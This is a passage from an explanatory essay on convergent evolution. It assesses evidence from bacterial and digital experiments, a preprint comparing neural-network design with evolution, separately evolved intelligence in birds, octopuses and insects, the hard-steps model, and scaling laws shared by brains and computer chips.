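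An earlier digital experiment, by Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami (2003), shows that whether a feature evolves can depend on rewards for the steps towards it. The hardest task was a logical operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved it, by different routes, when the environment also rewarded simpler operations, but none of 50 did when it rewarded only the hardest one. The software and the final task were the same in both cases, so a shared substrate and goal were not enough to make the outcome repeatable.

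### Coarse and fine descriptions

Whether two lineages evolved "the same" solution also depends on how closely one compares them. Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012), in *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, measured this by growing 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, about the highest temperature the bacteria could survive. They sequenced one genome from each population, excluded one population with a raised mutation rate, and compared the other 114.

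| Level of description | Average agreement between two populations |
|---|---|
| Exact mutation, leaving out those that don't change a protein | 2.6% |
| Gene | 20.2% |
| Operon (neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional unit (such as the genes for one protein complex) | 31.5% |

At the coarsest level, every population became fitter in the heat. The gene *ybaL* mutated in 65 populations, through changes ranging from single-letter substitutions to the loss of a long stretch of DNA. Many of these changes probably disabled the gene and so had the same effect.

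Populations agree more at coarser levels of description partly because broad categories are easier to match by chance. Each population had about 11 mutations, and *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes. If mutations struck genes at random, a gene mutated in one population would have about a 0.3% chance of being mutated in another. The observed 20.2% is far higher, which is good evidence of selection. But if all the genes were sorted into ten equal groups, a group with a mutation in one population would have about a 69% chance of having one in another, even without selection. A claim of convergence therefore requires comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance at the same level of description.

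Coarse descriptions can also hide different solutions. All 114 populations had a mutation either in two neighbouring genes for RNA polymerase, the machinery that copies genes into RNA, or in *rho*, the gene for a protein that stops the copying. At a coarse level, all of them changed how genes are copied. But populations with a mutation in one of these places tended not to have one in the other, and the two groups went on to acquire different further mutations. Tenaillon and colleagues found no difference in average fitness between the groups, so even one species under one strong pressure had at least two equally good solutions.

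### Inherited parts

Evolution can repeat itself exactly for reasons other than selection. In the heat experiment, 82 of the 119 large deletions appeared in identical form in at least two populations. Many of these deletions ended at repeated pieces of DNA that the ancestor already had. Cells easily lose the stretch between two such repeats, so the ancestor's genome made the same deletions likely to happen independently in different populations.

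Citrate use also depended on a gene the bacteria had inherited. *E. coli* already has *citT*, a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but normally switches it on only when there is no oxygen. In Lenski's population, an accidental duplication placed a copy of *citT* beside a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. Van Hofwegen and colleagues found the same kind of change in their mutants. When they started with bacteria that lacked *citT*, they got no citrate users.

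Eyes are the best-known example on a larger scale. The camera-like eyes of squid and vertebrates evolved separately, but both develop with the help of *Pax6*, a gene the two groups inherited from a common ancestor. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel activated the mouse version of this gene in parts of fruit fly larvae that normally become legs, wings or antennae. Extra eyes grew there, and they were the compound eyes of a fly. The mouse gene had started the process, and the fly's own genes had determined the kind of eye.

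The lens and camera-like arrangement are therefore convergent, but the use of *Pax6* is inherited. Biologists call this shared inheritance in separately evolved structures deep homology. It makes camera eyes weaker evidence than they first appear about what a lineage without these genes would evolve.

The same thing happens among closer relatives. *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* gives the example of sticklebacks, which repeatedly lose their armour plates through mutations in the same genes when they colonise streams with few predators. A survey of animals, plants and yeasts in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) found that similar traits have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes. This repeated use of the same genes makes evolution more predictable for lineages that have them.

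On four Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards independently evolved largely the same set of body types for living in different parts of the vegetation. Blount describes how day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean had similar opportunities but evolved a different set. Unnoticed differences between the islands may partly explain this contrast. Still, it fits the general finding of Blount, Lenski and Losos that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages diverge.

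The philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal argue that convergence can support law-like claims, but only when it is a valid natural experiment. In their view, many people who cite convergence against Gould treat very different cases as equally good evidence. A repeated outcome that depends on inherited developmental machinery may even support Gould, because it might never have appeared without that machinery.

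Their argument suggests three practical tests, which also apply to animal intelligence. The lineages should have reached the feature without relying on the same inherited mechanism. The description of the feature should be specific enough to make a chance match unlikely. Any general law should cover no more than the variety of lineages supports. The *Anolis* body types support a generalisation about *Anolis* on islands, but a law for every optimiser would need examples that differ at least as much as animals and machines do.

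### Spiro's comparison of AI design with evolution

In the preprint *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), independent researcher Theodor Spiro treats the design of neural networks as a kind of evolution, in which engineers produce variants and select among them using benchmark scores. He concludes that the statistical structure of evolution does not depend on the substrate.

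Spiro's main data come from ablations, experiments in which engineers remove or change one component of a network and measure the effect on the network's performance. He collected 935 of these from 161 papers and compared them with the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast, flies and other organisms. Of the 568 ablations that removed a whole component, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% made it better. In the organisms, between 1% and 6% of mutations were helpful. Spiro attributes the higher share in networks to engineers trying changes that they expect to work, and argues that the distribution of effects has the same overall shape in both.

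Much of the biological data in this comparison is reconstructed. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only one virus and one bacterial gene. For the other organisms, he generated artificial samples from published summaries, such as the share of mutations that are harmful. His closest match in shape is therefore between real AI results and a fruit fly curve that he generated. He also rescaled both sets of data to the same average and spread before comparing their shapes. Spiro acknowledges the reconstruction and says his main conclusions depend on the published figures instead.

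Those figures don't match especially well. About 52% of the fruit fly mutations were harmful, against 68% of the ablations. Another figure, β, describes how harmful effects divide between small and large. It is 0.65 for the AI data and about 0.4 for flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. Spiro gives a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 and wrongly places 0.65 within it.

The 13% figure may also depend more on how Spiro gathered his data than on how engineers search. He collected 140 ablations by hand, and none of them improved performance. A language model extracted the other 795 from papers, and about 15% of those improved it. Spiro's explanation is that the hand-collected cases were all removals of components, while the model also found substitutions, but the 13% is itself a figure for removals. The hand-collected cases came from landmark papers, whose designs may have had fewer useless parts,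 or the model may have misread some results.

Spiro says his results may reflect modularity, meaning that a system consists of distinct parts. Removing random parts from an airliner would usually do harm and occasionally be disastrous, even though airliners don't evolve as organisms do. Deliberately introduced errors in ordinary software have a similar distribution of effects. He concedes that modularity alone could explain the shape of the distribution he found, but argues that it doesn't explain all his results.

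He also finds that larger changes do more harm. Changing a setting was harmful in only 51% of cases, while replacing a component with a simpler one was harmful in 72%. But removing a component was harmful slightly less often than replacing it, and one would expect changing a setting to do less harm than either in almost any machine. He also finds that the number of named architectures rose along an S-shaped curve between 2012 and 2024. This is weak evidence of a common law, because many processes produce such curves, including the spread of a fashion.

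The study's closest parallel to convergent evolution is a list of 14 features, each invented three to five times by different research groups. They include attention, which lets a network give more weight to some inputs than others, and gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through. When Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no shared authors, attention and gating each still had four origins.

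Different authors can still read the same papers. Spiro accepts that biological lineages don't communicate as researchers do, and treats his counts as upper bounds. The inventors also started with much in common, including training by gradient descent and similar hardware. This shared starting point resembles the inheritance of *Pax6* more than the separate origins of the lens.

Spiro also describes the features very broadly. He compares attention with camera eyes because both gather information selectively, but an ear that can turn towards a sound does that too. He listed only features invented at least three times, so his list has the same weakness as Conway Morris's examples and can't show what share of AI designs recur.

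The 14 features may well be good solutions to common engineering problems, but the counts don't show that other optimisers would find them. A version of Travisano's experiment would be a better test. Researchers could start automated searches for network designs from several very different networks, run each search many times, and keep the searches from sharing results. They could then record which features appeared from every starting point, which appeared from only some, and which never reappeared.

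## What separately evolved animal minds have in common

Mammals, birds, insects and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) all include species that can solve unfamiliar problems. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review of research on memory and the perception of time, dates the split between the bird and mammal lineages to about 320 million years ago, and the split between cephalopods and vertebrates to more than 550 million. Insects split from vertebrates when cephalopods did, and from cephalopods somewhat later, but still more than 500 million years ago.

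Animals whose minds evolved separately can resemble each other in their abilities, their neural circuits, or their cells and how those cells develop. A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another.

### Abilities in crows and apes

In 2004, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in *The Mentality of Crows* that corvids (the crow family) and apes had separately evolved the same mental tool kit of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and the ability to think ahead. They believed both groups needed these tools to solve similar social and ecological problems, and that very different brains could provide them.

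Some of the evidence for thinking ahead comes from western scrub-jays, which hide food and return to it later. Raby, Clayton and colleagues (2007) shut jays in each of two rooms on alternate mornings, but served breakfast in only one. When the jays unexpectedly received nuts one evening, they hid more of them in the room without breakfast. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, scrub-jays plan regardless of what they want at the time, so hunger alone is a poor explanation for this behaviour.

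Ravens also appear to plan, since they save tools and tokens they can use or exchange later. But Johan Lind (2018) simulated animals that learn only by association, and their choices resembled the ravens'. Two animals that pass the same test may therefore do so in different ways.

Researchers have also often tested each corvid on its own speciality, such as tools for New Caledonian crows and hidden food for scrub-jays. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that these skills could be separate adaptations rather than signs of general intelligence. That study gave crows a visual memory task of the kind used with monkeys and found similar capacity. Rooks don't use tools in the wild, but *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* reports that they did about as well as New Caledonian crows in several tool tasks, which suggests that the underlying abilities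 evolved for something else.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the broadest comparison, in which eight young ravens took an adapted set of primate tests. They performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans in most areas. The case that corvids and apes converged on similar abilities is fairly strong, although weaker for planning than for performance on standard tests.

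### Neuron counts and layers

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, but weight is a poor guide to how many neurons a bird's brain contains. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include corvids such as ravens) have on average twice as many as primate brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'*, 2016).

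*Bird brains*, a commentary on this research, attributes the dense packing to the weight limit that flight imposes. If so, birds and primates evolved large numbers of forebrain neurons under quite different size limits. Neuron numbers may also affect behaviour. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, were also more innovative. This correlation doesn't establish that the extra neurons caused the innovation.

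Parrots and primates also share a large pathway between the pallium and the cerebellum. In parrots it runs through a midbrain nucleus, while in primates the main route runs through a different part of the brainstem. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that the nucleus is exceptionally large in parrots. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Crows match parrots in many tasks without the enlarged nucleus, so their kind of intelligence doesn't depend on it.

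The neocortex, the largest part of the pallium in mammals, has layers of cells crossed by vertical columns. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in bird brains. They found layers and columns in the pallium, with small circuits repeated across them. Anatomists had long thought that the bird pallium had only clusters of cells.

These layers exist only in sensory areas. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, contrast these areas with the nidopallium caudolaterale, which works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex but has no layers. In crows trained to report faint lights, the activity of neurons in this area matched what the crow reported rather than whether there had been a light.

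Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest a reason for the difference. Signals from the eye arrive as a map of the scene, and the simplest way to preserve a map is to lay it out on a sheet. If separate circuits then analyse each point for edges, colour and brightness, several sheets end up in a stack. Other areas may have no map to preserve. On this account, layers solve a problem in perception, and a brain can plan and decide without them. Like the prefrontal cortex, the unlayered area is a network hub with many connections to more specialised areas.

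### Cells and development

The sensory circuits of birds and mammals have the same three stages. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrating neurons, which pass them to output neurons whose fibres leave the pallium. Birds have one such circuit in a large bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge and another in the hyperpallium, at the top of the brain. Biologists have argued for decades over whether the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit. Three papers in *Science* in 2025 addressed the question with evidence from cells.

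In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked when neurons form by injecting embryos with a substance that dividing cells take up. In mice, output neurons form before the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus, and many integrating neurons form last. In the chick's ridge, the receiving neurons form first. In its hyperpallium, neurons that form on the same day become receiving, integrating and output neurons. The ridge also grows from a part of the embryonic brain that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately.

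That conclusion depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop as it did in the ancestor. The ancestor might have had the circuit, and its development might have changed afterwards. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but consider convergence the simpler explanation. They note that the circuits of the cerebellum, which birds and mammals did inherit, still form in the same order in both, and that nobody has described a three-stage pallial circuit in amphibians. They also found that the gecko's ridge develops like the chick's, but that in its dorsal cortex the output neurons form first, as in mice. Some of the resemblance between reptiles and mammals may therefore be inherited, although the gecko data come from too few embryos for statistical tests.

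The same study compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. These included excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire and carry signals through the three stages, and inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity. A program sorted equal numbers of neurons from both species into groups. In four of the six excitatory groups, more than 85% of the cells came from one species, but this was true of none of the four inhibitory groups.

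In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared the whole pallium of chickens with those of mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, as did many excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere had changed a great deal, except in the mesopallium, where some cells resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex so closely that the team considers them related by descent.

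In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Using this different kind of evidence, they also found that inhibitory neurons are very similar across species and excitatory neurons vary, with the closest match again between the mesopallium and the deep layers.

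| Feature of the bird pallium | Best current explanation of its resemblance to mammals |
|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons | Inheritance |
| Excitatory neurons of the hippocampus | Inheritance, for many types |
| Mesopallial neurons and deep cortical layers | Probably inheritance |
| Three-stage sensory circuits | Probably convergence |

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the Rueda-Alaña paper, compares bird and mammal brain circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also extends to ancestry, since both kinds of circuit developed in an inherited pallium with inherited types of inhibitory neuron, just as both kinds of wing developed from inherited forelimbs.

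Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, the main part of the ridge, grow from different regions of the embryo. Late in development they become so alike that they share several types of neuron, and the team found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were accessible in matching cells. The cells may have become similar because they do similar jobs in two sensory circuits. But every cell in a chicken has the same genome, so the converging cells already had almost everything in common.

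It is also unclear which common limit made bird and mammal circuits similar. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that both evolved under the same demands for efficiency, but they call this speculation. They support it by simulating randomly wired networks that grow as the chick and mouse circuits do. The natural order of growth generally scored higher than shuffled orders, but the score measures how random the wiring is, so the result is weak evidence about energy or speed.

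### Octopuses and insects

Cephalopods are a harder test because they have no pallium. *Time in mind* describes a memory experiment in which cuttlefish learned that the same cue led to different outcomes in different settings. Later they had to choose between identical cues, so they could succeed only by remembering where and under what conditions they had learned each rule. Scrub-jays do something similar when they remember what they hid and where.

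An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. Germán Sumbre and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between an octopus's brain and one of its arms, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended almost as it does in an intact animal. Circuits in the arm can apparently control much of the movement, so the brain doesn't have to calculate all of it.

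The arms are not independent of the brain, however. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) trained octopuses to reach through a transparent maze with one arm. Part of the route was above the water, so the arm couldn't taste its way to the food. The octopuses learned to guide the arm by sight, so information from the eyes must have reached it through the brain. The octopus shows that animal intelligence doesn't require a brain that controls every movement, but it isn't evidence that intelligence could do without a central brain altogether.

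In the octopus's vertical lobe, which is important for learning, incoming signals spread across millions of small neurons and then pass to far fewer large ones. The mushroom bodies of insects have the same layout. In a fruit fly, about 150 neurons carry smell signals to roughly 2,000 small cells on each side of the brain, and these connect to a few dozen output neurons. Spreading signals out makes similar inputs easier to tell apart, which would help any learner that has to associate them with different outcomes. Convergent evolution is the usual explanation for the resemblance, but some biologists, including Nicholas Strausfeld, argue that the memory centres of insects and vertebrates descend from one ancestral structure.

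Caroline Albertin and colleagues (2015) found 168 protocadherin genes in an octopus genome, more than twice as many as mammals have. Protocadherins help developing neurons make the right connections. The gene family is ancient but expanded separately in octopuses and vertebrates, so here too convergence began with genes inherited from a common ancestor.

Insects have some of the same abilities with far fewer neurons. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) taught bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that watched a trained bee move the furthest of three balls later chose the nearest one, even when it was a different colour, so they had not simply copied what they saw. A bee has about a million neurons, compared with about two billion in a raven, so not every kind of flexible behaviour requires a large number of neurons. Nobody has shown that bees can match ravens across a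 wide range of tasks.

### Social and ecological explanations

*Ravens parallel great apes* sets out two main explanations for the evolution of primate intelligence. The ecological explanation is that intelligence helps animals find and extract food. The social explanation is that it helps them cooperate, keep track of relationships and anticipate what others will do. Studies have found that primates with more complex social lives tend to have a larger neocortex. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species, diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

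Evidence from corvids can't settle the dispute because it fits both explanations. Corvids depend on food that varies with place and season, and many have complicated social relationships. Hiding food involves both kinds of demand, since a jay has to remember where its stores are and protect them from other jays.

Most octopuses live alone, and many die after a year or two, usually without meeting their young. In *Grow Smart and Die Young*, Piero Amodio and colleagues (2019) propose that cephalopods became intelligent after their ancestors lost their shells. Without shells, they had to outwit many kinds of predator, but could also hunt in places that a shelled animal could not reach.

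If this is right, group living is not necessary for intelligence, although it may still have driven it in primates and crows. The social explanation holds up better if the pressure towards intelligence can come from any opponents that respond, whether or not they belong to the same species. Kulveit and Hadshar hypothesised that modelling rivals keeps bringing benefits when modelling a fixed environment no longer does. An octopus that hides from fish and stalks crabs also has to deal with animals that react to it.

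### Whether intelligence is easy to evolve

If intelligence evolved several times, it may be easy to evolve. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined a related argument, that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. They note that this argument is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some facts must be true for anyone to be there to observe them.

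Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a hundred, or on one in a trillion trillion. If the universe is large enough, some planets will have it in either case, and everyone who asks the question will live on one of them. Our own existence would then look the same to us whether intelligence was easy or extremely hard to evolve. (Philosophers disagree about this. On one rule of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, our existence favours theories on which there are more observers, and so favours easy evolution.)

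Our own intelligence is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because we could not have asked the question if our ancestors had stayed simple. This problem mostly doesn't apply to crows, since we could still have asked it if birds had not become intelligent. Crow intelligence is therefore evidence about how hard it is for something like a crow to evolve from the common ancestor of birds and mammals. Octopus intelligence provides similar evidence about evolution from the much older ancestor that octopuses share with us.

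The selection effect still applies to everything that happened before the common ancestor. The pallium studies give an example. Birds and mammals inherited the right kind of inhibitory neurons from the same animal, so birds are no evidence against the possibility that such neurons were very unlikely to evolve. Octopuses are better evidence on this point, but they too inherited neurons and many of the genes that neurons use. Earth may also be unusually favourable to intelligence, which would help all its lineages.

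As with citrate use in bacteria, convergence also does not show that any given lineage is likely to become intelligent. Most lineages of birds, reptiles and molluscs did not produce anything like a crow or an octopus.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared after most of Earth's habitable period had passed. Carter thought this would be a strange coincidence unless intelligent life normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

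In the usual version of his model, evolution has to complete *n* steps in order within a habitable period *T*. Step *i* happens at a constant rate λ<sub>*i*</sub>, and a step is hard if its expected waiting time, 1/λ<sub>*i*</sub>, is much longer than *T*. The chance of completing all the steps by time *t* is then approximately

*P*(*t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λ<sub>*n*</sub> · *t*<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

On the rare planets that succeed within *T*, the chance that the last step had happened by time *t* is *P*(*t*)/*P*(*T*) = (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The rates cancel out, so on planets that have observers, a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years takes about as long as one with an expected wait of 100 trillion. On average, the steps are evenly spaced, with *T*/(*n* + 1) left after the last one. If Earth is habitable for a total of about 5.5 billion years and has about 1 billion left, *n* is four or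 five.

Popular candidates for hard steps, meaning very improbable steps in evolution, are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, and human language or technology. Evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that there was no hard step between the first animals with simple nervous systems and crow-like intelligence, though there may have been hard steps before and after.

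Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that an innovation may look unique because its other origins died out without a trace, which could also explain the 23 unrepeated innovations in Vermeij's count. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have changed the environment or taken the available opportunities, preventing a repeat.

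They also explain the timing differently. For most of Earth's history, the air had too little oxygen for an animal like us. If each innovation followed fairly soon after the planet became suitable for it, humans arrived late because oceans and atmospheres change slowly. That would explain Carter's coincidence without any improbable steps.

This removes much of the timing evidence for hard steps, but doesn't show that the steps were easy. Both models fit the sequence of events on Earth, which is the only one we have. The slow rise of oxygen may itself have depended on luck. Mills and colleagues propose looking for more evidence, such as signs of independent origins that were later lost, and oxygen on planets around other stars. Finding oxygen produced by life on many planets would be strong evidence against a hard step in the evolution of photosynthesis.

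The remaining objection is that technological intelligence, the kind that builds on its own inventions over generations, has arisen only once on Earth, so convergence cannot correct for the selection effect. But a single origin is not strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans went from the first cities to spaceflight in about 6,000 years, which left almost no time for a second species to follow, so whichever species came first would have found itself alone.

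The other intelligent lineages suggest that a capable brain doesn't quickly lead to technology. Toothed whales have had large brains for well over ten million years without developing any. But dolphins have no hands and can't make fire under water, so the obstacle may be their bodies and habitat rather than a lack of intelligence.

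## Energy, wiring and size in brains and computer chips

Crows and octopuses inherited neurons from a common ancestor, but computer chips have no such ancestry, so common descent can't explain why a chip resembles an animal's brain. The resemblance may instead exist because chips and brains face the same limit, because engineers borrowed from biology, or because the match is a loose statistical one that many unrelated systems would also show.

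### One model for blood vessels and wires

A mammal must deliver oxygen to all its tissues, and a chip must deliver bits to all its transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. In *Energy and time determine scaling in biological and computer designs* (2016), Moses, Bezerra and colleagues modelled both as networks that minimise the product of energy and time, *E* × *T*. Making a chip ten times faster lowers this product as much as cutting its energy use to a tenth.

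They then worked out how *E* and *T* change with *N*, the number of transistors or capillaries. Both follow power laws, which means each is proportional to *N* raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is 0.5, for example, 100 times as many transistors use 10 times as much power. For chips, the derivation has four steps.

1. The area of the chip stays the same, so transistors have to shrink as engineers add more of them. The distance between neighbours falls as *N*<sup>−1/2</sup>.
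2. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire is proportional to the wire's length. If most connections are local, the total grows as *N* × *N*<sup>−1/2</sup> = *N*<sup>1/2</sup>. The energy used by the transistors themselves grows at the same rate.
3. The delay in a wire depends on its length divided by its width. Both shrink together, so the delay doesn't change.
4. Power is energy divided by time, so it grows as *N*<sup>1/2</sup>. Throughput, the number of computations per second, grows as *N*.

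The first prediction fits the data closely. Across 523 microprocessors, whose transistor counts span about six orders of magnitude, power grew with an exponent of 0.495 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.53). Throughput in 100 Intel chips grew with an exponent of 1.11 (1.07 to 1.15), slightly faster than predicted. That exponent would have been 1.5 if the switching speed of transistors had been the bottleneck, so Moses and colleagues conclude that the wires limit chips.

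The close fit for power may be partly luck. The model treats voltage as constant, although it fell about five-fold over the period. Energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this alone would cut energy use 25-fold. Over a million-fold range of transistor counts, that would lower the predicted exponent from 0.5 to about 0.27. Something else the model leaves out, such as faster clocks or larger chips, must have made up the difference.

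The chip model also contains no trade-off between energy and time. In its equations, wire width affects only the delay, and the share of long-distance connections affects only the energy, so a designer can minimise energy and delay separately. Any other way of weighing energy against time would give the same exponents, so the chip data can't show that engineers minimise the product of the two.

In mammals, a larger *N* means more tissue. Each capillary supplies a region that uses oxygen at a fixed rate, so the tissue's energy use grows in proportion to *N*. Pumping the blood also takes energy, because vessels resist the flow. Suppose every vessel splits into two and is 2<sup>1/*D*</sup> times as wide as each branch. If *D* is 2, the two branches have the same total cross-section as their parent, and the blood flows at the same speed. But blood has to slow down before it reaches the capillaries,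 because their walls are thin and oxygen needs time to leave the blood, so *D* must be greater than 2. Moses and colleagues calculate that supply matches demand at every body size when *D* is 24/11, or about 2.18. The total cross-section then grows by about 6% at each fork.

Moses and colleagues tested this value of *D* against the metabolic rates of mammals and found that 2.50 fits best, which means the vessels' total cross-sectional area grows by 15% at each fork. The effect of *D* compounds over successive forks. In a body with roughly ten billion capillaries, as in a human, a *D* of 2.18 would slow the blood only about seven-fold between the aorta and the capillaries, while 2.50 would slow it 100-fold. Moses and colleagues say that blood slows by several orders of magnitude. They accept that *D* may differ between large and small vessels, so using one value for the whole body is a simplification.

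### The dispute over the 3/4 exponent

The mammal half of the comparison also depends on a disputed law. In the 1930s, the physiologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's resting metabolic rate is roughly proportional to its mass to the power 3/4. An elephant 100,000 times as heavy as a mouse would use energy about 5,600 times as fast. According to an older theory, metabolic rate should be proportional to the area of the skin, through which heat escapes. The exponent would then be 2/3, and the elephant would use energy only about 2,200 times as fast.

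In 1997, Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from a model in which blood vessels waste as little energy as possible. Craig White and Roger Seymour (2003) reanalysed the mammal data, corrected for body temperature, and got 2/3. Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010) found that the relationship between body mass and energy use is slightly curved on logarithmic axes, with both small and very large mammals using more energy than a straight line predicts. The exponent therefore depends on which sizes of animal a study includes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

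Moses and colleagues say their model produces this curve naturally. It adds the energy the tissue uses to the energy used for pumping. The two grow at different rates, so their sum doesn't follow a straight line. Its mean squared error is 0.0271, compared with 0.0287 for an extended version of West's model and 0.0277 for a model that Kolokotrones's group designed to fit the curve. These differences are too small to show which mechanism is right.

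The exponent also differs between kinds of organism. Moses and colleagues cite earlier work in which metabolic rate grows faster than size in bacteria, in proportion to size in single-celled protists, and more slowly than size in animals. Bacteria and protists have no blood vessels, so this pattern supports the idea that delivery networks limit metabolic rate in animals. The 3/4 exponent is therefore at most a rule for animals with such networks.

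Chip designers didn't copy the circulation of mammals, so borrowing is unlikely to explain the similarity. Mammals and chips are both limited by the energy and time it takes to supply many parts through a network. But their scaling exponents differ, because transistors shrink as their number grows while cells stay much the same size. Knowing the exponent for mammals would therefore not have been enough to predict the one for chips.

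### Rent's rule

In the 1960s, E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regularity in computer circuits. If a block contains *N* components, the number of connections *C* between that block and the rest of the circuit is roughly

*C* = *kN*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *k* is the average number of connections per component and *p*, the Rent exponent, is between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0.75, a block with 16 times as many components has 8 times as many outside connections.

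The exponent indicates how much of the wiring is long-range. If components on a flat grid connect only to their neighbours, only those at the edge of a block have outside connections, so the number of these connections grows as *N*<sup>1/2</sup>. In a three-dimensional grid, it grows as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, because the surface of a block grows at that rate. More long-range connections raise the exponent.

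In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (2010), Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues compared a computer circuit, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and two maps of the human brain. They measured the exponent in two ways. First, they ignored physical positions and repeatedly divided each network to cut as few connections as possible. Second, they placed 5,000 boxes at random over the physical layout and counted the connections that crossed each box's boundary.

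| Network | Number of parts | Exponent ignoring positions | The same after random rewiring | Exponent from the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 440 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Human brain, from the sizes of regions | 104 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Human brain, from traced fibres | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The exponents in the first column fall between 0.73 and 0.78 for all four networks. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* describes such similarities as convergent design, driven by the need to limit wiring.

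The match is weaker evidence than it looks. After random rewiring, the worm's exponent was 0.79, well within the margin of error of the real value (0.77 ± 0.06). The chip circuit is a small standard test case, and the connections in one of the human maps were inferred from which brain regions vary together in size across 259 people. *The fractal brain*, a review, still treats it as an open question whether Rent's rule applies to the mammalian neocortex. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a study of the fruit fly, notes that the rule has no underlying theory and holds for almost every system where it has been measured, largely regardless of what the system computes. Because the pattern is so common, finding it in both brains and chips doesn't tell us much about what those two in particular share.

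The exponent also varies between circuits. Moses and colleagues' model needs a value of about 0.5, which they say real chips approach. If a chip's exponent were 0.73, the value Bassett and colleagues measured, the energy used by its wires would grow as *N*<sup>0.73</sup> under the model's equations, and the predicted exponent for power would no longer be 0.5.

Bassett and colleagues' rewiring experiment is more informative. They kept every part in place and the number of connections the same, but rearranged the connections to make them as short as they could. The Rent exponents fell to between 0.43 and 0.59, so shorter wiring came with less complex connections. In the human map from traced fibres, the average connection was about twice as long as in this shortened version and less than half as long as in a randomly wired one. The circuit's average connection was over six times as long as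 in its shortened version and 71% as long as in a random one.

Both brains and circuits therefore seem to use extra wire to get more complex connections, which suggests they face the same trade-off. But by this measure, the human brain's wiring is much more efficient than the circuit's.

### The energy used by signals

Long connections use energy as well as space. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that computation in the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. They also found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy than the physical ideal, known as Landauer's bound, so this bound is not what limits it.

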